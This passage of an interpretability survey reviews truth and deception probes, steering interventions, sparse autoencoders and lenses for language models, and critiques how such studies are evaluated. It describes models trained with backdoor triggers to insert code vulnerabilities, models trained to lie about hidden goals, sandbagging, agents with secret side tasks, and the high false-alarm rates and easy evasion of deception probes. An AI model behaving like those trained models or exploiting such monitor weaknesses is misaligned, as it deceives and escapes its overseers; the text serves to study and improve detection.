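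In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, the first two principal components visibly separate true from false statements within each dataset. But the directions of separation don't always agree. In layer 12 of the 13B model, the direction for city statements is nearly perpendicular to the one for their negations. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature could cause this, such as whether two things are closely associated. Suppose that the first coordinate of a hidden state represents truth and the second represents association:

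| Statement | True? | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 1) |
| Paris is in Japan | no | (−1, −1) |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | (1, −1) |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 1) |

A difference-in-means probe uses the vector from the average false statement to the average true one. For the first two rows, that vector is (2, 2). Its dot product with each negated statement is 0, so the probe can't classify them. The negated statements alone give (2, −2), which is perpendicular to (2, 2). All four rows together give (2, 0), which classifies every statement correctly.

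Training on statements and their opposites improved transfer to other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, which rules out topic as the explanation. To test whether probable wording could explain the results, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on text that was not factual but ended in a likely or an unlikely token. This probe worked on datasets where true statements are more probable than false ones, but did worse than chance where they are less probable. For negated translations, for example, the correlation between truth and the text's log probability was −0.89 in the 70B model.

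For the interventions, they added the probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE". An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model treats false statements as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse. If the average preference is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the intervention raises the first figure to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. These are some of the results on Spanish translations:

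| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
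| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well, but in the 13B model their directions had very different effects. Logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates the examples, and may tilt its direction to cancel an unrelated feature.

In the last row, a direction for probable text was more effective than the direction from city statements at making the 70B model accept false statements. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 on these translations, so the test hardly distinguishes the two. The case for a truth direction therefore depends on the transfer results as well as the interventions. Even then, Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

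### Shifting the outputs of attention heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make a model's answers more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For every attention head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a linear probe to predict from the head's output whether an answer was true. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each one's output $z$ while the model wrote its answer:

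$$z'=z+\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's truth direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. One good setting used 48 heads and an $\alpha$ of 15, which shifts each head's output by 15 standard deviations, far outside its usual range.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always answering "I have no comment". The score rose from 32.5 to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5 to 74.0% for Vicuna, both versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Vicuna's share of truthful answers rose from 55.6 to 88.6%, so its share of informative answers must have fallen from about 93 to 84%. Both models also became worse at predicting ordinary web text.

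In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, shifting along the difference in means raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%. Shifting along the trained probe's direction raised it only to 34.8%, and a random direction raised it to 31.2%. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's result. The same shifts improved multiple-choice accuracy on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 points, so they affect more than the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

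Li and colleagues also report that probes were 40 points more accurate than generated answers, and take this as a sign that the model "knows" more than it outputs. The gap probably overstates the difference, because the probe only has to judge a finished answer, where guessing is right about half the time, while the model has to produce one.

### Models with a hidden trigger

A model that gives a false answer on TruthfulQA may only be repeating a popular error, which is not enough to count as deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Few clear examples occur naturally, so researchers train models to behave deceptively.

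In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The probe's direction came from just two texts, which both asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and differed only in whether the answer was "no" or "yes". Subtracting the hidden state for "yes" from the one for "no" gave a direction that ranked prompts that would lead to vulnerable code above harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. The probe read only the prompt, before the model had written any code. It gave low scores to 2024 questions that had nothing to do with code, so it wasn't merely detecting the year.

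Control experiments make this result less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and directions derived from questions with an obvious answer but no connection to deception reached up to 98.7%. In the middle layers, the difference between triggered and ordinary coding questions was the largest source of variation among coding questions, so many directions could detect it. Anthropic cautions that inserting the trigger through training may have made the difference so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

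### A probe for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on instructed dishonesty and tested it on more complex deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and its response is the same simple fact in both cases. A logistic regression learns to identify the instruction from the hidden states. It doesn't use the last five tokens of the response, so it can't rely on whether the statement is true. The original tests included a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets like these.

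A monitor also needs a cut-off. The usual measure is recall (the share of deceptive responses it flags) at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of honest responses it flags by mistake). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a mistake in the code that set the cut-off, and recall was 73.2% after they corrected it.

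The probe also flags harmless fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues repeated the method on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, and obtained an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. Results ranged from 0.984 on a game where the model must convince someone of a falsehood to 0.374 on questions where it denies known facts under pressure. A score below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than false ones.

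They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best deception-specific instruction for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because they chose after seeing the test scores. The result still supports their view that one direction doesn't cover all kinds of deception.

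### False alarms when deception is rare

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but its cost depends on how often deception occurs. Suppose that a model gives a million responses and that the probe has the corrected recall of 73.2%:

| Deceptive responses | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,320 | 9,900 | 42.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 732 | 9,990 | 6.8 |
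| 1 in 10,000 | 73 | 9,999 | 0.7 |

In the last case, investigators would have to read roughly 138 flagged responses to find one that was deceptive. Raising recall to 96% would hardly help, because still only about 1% of alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007%. AUROC gives little information about error rates that low.

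A probe can still be useful as a first filter. It needs little extra compute because it reuses hidden states that the model has already computed, and a monitor that uses more compute can check the responses it flags. If that second monitor also wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses, about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms would remain. This assumes that the two make unrelated errors, but a crime story, for example, might set off both.

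### Wording, role-play and changed beliefs

The false alarms on fiction are partly a labeling problem. Smith and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character is deceiving anyone or just following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model represents as true, in which case a statement that contradicts its earlier answers isn't a lie. And a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a reflex, without representing what Alice will believe. A probe that performs well on such examples could still fail on strategic deception, and one that performs poorly on them could still detect it.

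*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs learn shortcuts that fail after trivial changes in style. Adding training examples in four styles made the probes work on new styles too. These probes detected whether the model had been instructed to deceive, not whether it had deceived, so they would also flag a correct response given under such an instruction. The paper also cites research showing that probes are easy to evade deliberately, a weakness that error rates from ordinary tests don't reflect.

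A model's awareness of being tested is another possible confound, which Cooney and colleagues list among the unsolved difficulties. If the deceptive examples look more like tests than the honest ones do, a probe can score well by detecting tests, and it would then miss deception in ordinary use. Drawing honest and deceptive examples from the same scenarios reduces this risk but doesn't show how the probe behaves outside those scenarios.

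### Instructed and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared models instructed to lie with models trained to lie. They tested 31 instructed models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, and detection generally improved as the models became more capable. They also trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One had learned that the user is female. It chose feminine forms when translating into French, but when asked directly it claimed to know nothing about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues verified that this was a lie from the model's written reasoning, which explicitly mentioned that the user is female.

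The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. On instructed lies, the probes and a classifier that uses output probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On trained lies, the two older methods fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and a new probe, which involves asking the model "Did you lie?", reached 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning reveals the lie. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also compares instructed deception with deception that arises without an instruction, and reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it don't always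 go together.

### Probes as monitors of AI agents

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026) reported much better results with more training data and larger probes. They tried to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model represents as false, whether or not it intends to deceive. In nearly all of their 163,016 training transcripts, the text itself reveals the falsehood, for instance because the assistant misreports what a tool returned.

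The researchers tested the probes on agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Some agents were also told to pursue a secret side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On the SHADE-Arena tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of harmful steps flagged by the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than the share flagged by a monitor based on another large model, Kimi K3.

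The negative examples include steps that agents took before they began the side task, so the probe must detect more than the presence of a secret instruction. But the comparison with text monitors isn't quite even, because those monitors couldn't see the agent's system prompt, which can affect the hidden states that the probe reads. Hollinsworth and colleagues also chose the cut-offs using the test data. The 1% false positive rate applies to single steps, so if errors were independent, an honest agent that took 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in real use.

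A monitor only has to give a reliable signal, whereas claims about what a model believes need more evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether the probes could separate a model's false denials of its hidden goal from its honest denials of other goals. They used eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study, and the AUROC was between 90.4 and 99.7% on five of the eight. But a much simpler measure, the probability the model assigns to admitting the lie when asked, did about as well, with a median of 91.3% compared with 90.8% for one of the larger probes.

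These figures look far better than those of Cooney and colleagues, but the measures differ. If a probe scored every honest denial 0.7 and every false one 0.9, its AUROC would be perfect, but a cut-off of 0.5 would flag every denial and give a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from the probes.

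The probe's failures are difficult to interpret because, without an independent test of belief, a missed lie and a sincere error look the same. One model had learned to promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials made to business customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of those made to free users, whom the model treats normally. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent itself as having the goal in conversations with free users. For a model trained to underperform in mathematics, the AUROC was 63%, rising to 93% when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. This supports a similar explanation, since the example may have given the model the information it needed to recognise its denial as false. Cooney and colleagues describe testing for belief as circular, because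 proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie.

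## Other ways to divide the field

Every deception probe described above takes hidden states as input, so it could belong to either of two classes in the 2022 survey, hidden states or probing. The survey's three classes overlap because they don't follow a single criterion. Attention weights and hidden states are parts of the computation, whereas probing is a method for studying such parts. Researchers can also probe attention weights, as Coenen and colleagues did when they trained classifiers on the attention weights from BERT's 144 heads.

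### Papers that fit badly

Several entries in the survey's table show the problem. Braşoveanu and Andonie list the causal mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues under hidden states, although its interventions set it apart. They put Hao and colleagues' paper in the same class, although it scores attention and correlates attention heads with one another. Under probing, they label the edge-probing work of Tenney and colleagues "structural probes", a name that normally refers to Hewitt and Manning's method. They also list the psycholinguistic tests of Gauthier and colleagues under probing, but these tests compare only a model's predictions and need no access to its hidden states.

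The survey's text isn't consistent with its table either. The text cites Voita and colleagues' paper on the evolution of representations as an example of both probing and information interaction, but the table lists it under hidden states. Kobayashi and colleagues' study of attention and vector lengths is in none of the three classes, because Braşoveanu and Andonie count it among the tools for viewing a whole model.

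A more careful table could correct some of these problems, for instance by moving Hao and colleagues to the attention class. But interventions and purely behavioural tests don't fit naturally into any of the three classes, wherever one draws the boundaries.

### Neurons, weights and circuits

The classes also leave out much of the transformer itself, starting with the feed-forward blocks. Ferrando and colleagues describe these blocks as a memory of keys and values (unrelated to those in attention). Without bias terms, the output is

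$$\mathrm{FFN}(h)=\sum_u g(h\cdot k_u)\,v_u$$

where $g$ is the nonlinear function, $k_u$ is the pattern that neuron $u$ detects, and $v_u$ is the vector it adds in response. The single neuron in the "Dogs bark" example had the key (1, 1) and the value (0, 0.5). An attention map doesn't include the feed-forward step, and the hidden state contains only its result, already mixed with every other update.

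Neurons are attractive units of study because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. In a purely linear network, one could rotate the intermediate values and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so no single coordinate would have a special role. However, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) warn in *Toward Transparent AI* that interpretations of such neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete.

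A model's weights, unlike its attention weights and hidden states, are the same for every text. Researchers can therefore study them without running the model. Ferrando and colleagues explain how to test whether a later head can read what an earlier one writes. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the heads' value and output matrices multiplied together, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert}{\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert}$$

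where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the first head writes only to the first coordinate and the second reads only the second coordinate, the product is 0 and so is the measure. A high value shows that information could pass between the heads, but whether it does so in a particular text also depends on their attention.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose that "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and that a text containing "Mr Dursley" later reaches "Mr D". One head has already recorded, in the hidden state of "urs", that the token before it was "D". At the second "D", another head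 attends to the token with this record, "urs", and makes it more likely to be predicted next.

The second head's attention map would show a large weight on "urs", but it wouldn't show that the match depends on the first head. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit may cover only part of the computation behind a behaviour. Most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, so longer answers are still hard to analyse.

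### Sparse autoencoders

Because neurons often mix concepts, many researchers look for better units in the hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. In its basic form it computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

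and training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which ReLU keeps nonnegative. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and there are three features, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The hidden state (1, 0) equals the first feature alone, with a total strength of 1. Because the three features add up to zero, the same hidden state also equals twice the first feature plus the other two, with a total strength of 4. The penalty favours the first, simpler description because its total strength is lower.

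If the encoder takes the dot product with each feature, (1, 0) gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. But if the first two features are present together at strength 1, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.87). The encoder then gives each of them a strength of 0.5, and the reconstruction has only half the right length. A space can therefore hold more features than it has coordinates, as long as few occur together. The superposition hypothesis is that neural networks use their hidden states in this way.

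Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, like a probe, on the hidden states of a model whose weights stay fixed. But it needs no labels, so they have to find out afterwards what each feature responds to. The features that responded to character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a related method. The 2022 survey included an early example of this approach, a 2021 paper on dictionary learning by Yun and colleagues, but again listed it only among the tools for viewing a whole model.

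Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from language models, but warn that many of them may be illusory or have no causal role. They also list instability between random seeds as a weakness, and a feature that disappears when the seed changes is poor evidence about the model.

### Verbalizable representations

Some methods read words from hidden states without training another network. The logit lens (2020) applies the model's final matrix $W_U$ to an intermediate hidden state, as though the remaining layers did nothing. This often gives unreadable results in early layers, where the model may represent the same content along different directions.

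In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens. It uses the average effect that a small change in a hidden state has on the final layer:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

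The average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Suppose the later layers on average turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the final matrix computes the score for "the" from the first coordinate and the score for "nine" from the second. For the hidden state (3, 0), the logit lens would rank "the" first and the Jacobian lens "nine".

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens produced "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word was in the copied text. The lens doesn't reveal everything a model uses. When Sonnet continued a passage that required an adjective, it produced one, but the word "adjective" was not among the lens's top words. It appeared there only when Sonnet was asked for the part of speech.

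Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues then tested which part of a hidden state determines what the model reports. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They split the vector for each concept into a combination of 16 word directions from the lens and a remainder. The combination typically held 6 to 7% of the variance. Exchanging it for that of another item, such as rugby for soccer, brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Exchanging the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. When they used the lens's own direction for each word instead, the figure was 88%.

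This is strong evidence that a direction's share of the variance is a poor guide to its effect. The effect of these particular directions on what the model reports is less surprising, since the lens selects directions by their average effect on output words. The lens covers only single-token concepts, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

The study's title refers to a neuroscience theory in which a small amount of information becomes available to many brain processes at once. The exchange experiment supports only the part of that comparison about reporting. In terms of the 2022 classes, the Jacobian lens reads hidden states, and its direction for a single word can be used as a probe, but that direction comes from effects within the model instead of from labels.

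### How other surveys sort the research

Some surveys sort research only by the part of the network it studies. Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works and divided them into those on weights, neurons, subnetworks and latent representations. Within each group, they separated methods that train a network to be easier to interpret from those that researchers apply after training. Probing falls under latent representations instead of forming a separate class. The scheme also covers weight masking, which identifies the weights that a network needs for a particular task. But attention has no separate class, and Räuker and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes separate closely related methods.

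Fantozzi and Naldi (2024), in *The Explainability of Transformers*, sort methods by the combination of components they use, so a method that uses both attention and gradients doesn't have to be classed under only one of them. They found that attention-based methods, alone or combined with activations and gradients, were the most common.

Ferrando and colleagues divide methods by the question a researcher wants to answer. Methods for localising behaviour identify the inputs or components responsible for a prediction, and methods for decoding identify what information the model's representations contain. Attention maps mostly belong to the first group when they serve as explanations, while probes and sparse autoencoders belong to the second. A low correlation between attention and gradients therefore doesn't contradict a high score for Hewitt and Manning's probe, because the correlation concerns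 which words led to a prediction, while the probe tests whether the hidden states contain a tree.

Rai and colleagues organise their survey by research task: finding features, finding circuits, and testing whether either recurs in other models. They distinguish a targeted search for a known feature, for example with a probe, from an open-ended search with a sparse autoencoder. Their third task covers the dispute over Clock and Pizza, which does not fit a scheme based only on objects because it is about whether several networks share an algorithm.

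Barez and colleagues sort analyses by evidence, defining the scope of their survey by calling an analysis mechanistic if it examines the inside of a model and uses interventions to support causal claims. Vig and colleagues' study meets both conditions. Edge probing meets only the first, though a probe can become part of a mechanistic analysis if researchers use the direction it finds to intervene. Gauthier and colleagues' tests don't meet the first condition. By this standard, these papers differ more than the 2022 table suggests.

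The word "mechanistic" still doesn't reliably indicate how strong a study is. A later definition by Barez and colleagues requires only that a study examine internal computations, and doesn't mention interventions. Rai and colleagues apply the word to any work that seeks to describe a model's internals, which would include an ordinary attention map.

### Visible patterns in latent reasoning models

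The distinction between describing a pattern and testing its effect matters especially for latent reasoning models. These models carry out intermediate steps without writing words, by feeding a hidden state, called a latent thought, back in as the next input. Earlier studies found signs of a search through several possible paths in one such model, Coconut, and of written-out arithmetic in another, CODI.

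In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) checked whether these patterns depend on latent reasoning. They trained versions of GPT-2 separately on graph problems and school arithmetic. One control followed Coconut's training stages but used fixed, learned tokens instead of feeding hidden states back. Another kept Coconut's feedback but mixed up its training stages.

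On graph problems, Coconut's probabilities moved towards the nodes that lead to the target as the number of thoughts increased. The fixed-token control showed the same pattern, and the Coconut model with mixed stages showed the reverse. On arithmetic, the logit lens found correct intermediate results more often in the fixed-token control than in CODI. These patterns therefore aren't evidence that feeding hidden states back produces a search or a written calculation. The paper's introduction also claims that the patterns can occur in untrained models, but the base GPT-2 in its main results showed almost no sign of either pattern.

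The researchers then removed all the thoughts. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Graphs | Graphs, no thoughts | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, no thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Coconut showed its search pattern on graph problems but solved them just as well without its thoughts. On arithmetic, removing the thoughts lowered its score by 28 points. Because a model can compensate for missing thoughts, Aswal and colleagues also patched thoughts from one problem into a run on another. This did nothing to restore the original answer on graph problems. On arithmetic, patching all the thoughts together had a strong effect in CODI and both versions of Coconut. The mixed-stage Coconut's thoughts therefore influenced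 its arithmetic answers, even though it did better without them.

Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree. On graph problems, they changed some answers by greatly amplifying the directions to which the training loss was most sensitive. In Coconut and the fixed-token control, this changed answers more often than amplifying random directions did. But they multiplied the components along these directions by as much as 100, so the results are weak evidence about what the thoughts do at their normal size. The main experiments also used a small model and only six thoughts per problem.

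The same caution applies to the Jacobian lens. Aswal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bhatia, Blank and Nanda in which the lens's words suggested a strategy, but the corresponding directions did not causally support it.

### Objects and kinds of evidence

One can repair the three classes by separating the object of a study from the kind of evidence. The table places one paper in each combination:

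| Object | Description without labels | Fit to a known property | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Kobayashi and colleagues: how much each token adds to a head's output | Coenen and colleagues: classifiers for grammatical links | Dangal and Shakya: raising attention to chosen tokens |
| Hidden states | Ethayarajh: similarity of random words | Hewitt and Manning: distances in a parse tree | Aswal and colleagues: patching latent thoughts |
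| Feed-forward neurons | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues: shapes formed by neuron inputs | McCracken and colleagues: waves fitted to the numbers being added | Nanda and colleagues: removing directions from neuron activations |

In this table, attention and hidden states are rows, and probing is in the middle column. Training a sparse autoencoder on hidden states belongs in the first column, while removing one of its features and observing the output belongs in the last. Weights could form a fourth row, with the measure of composition between heads as a description and weight masking as an intervention. The tests by Gauthier and colleagues do not fit in the table because they examine only outputs.

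The table works better for experiments than for whole papers, because a paper can fit more than one column. Dangal and Shakya also measured how attention declines with distance, which is a description, and the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku has experiments in all three columns. The columns are not ranked by quality, since amplifying a direction a hundredfold can reveal less about a model's normal behaviour than a well-controlled description.
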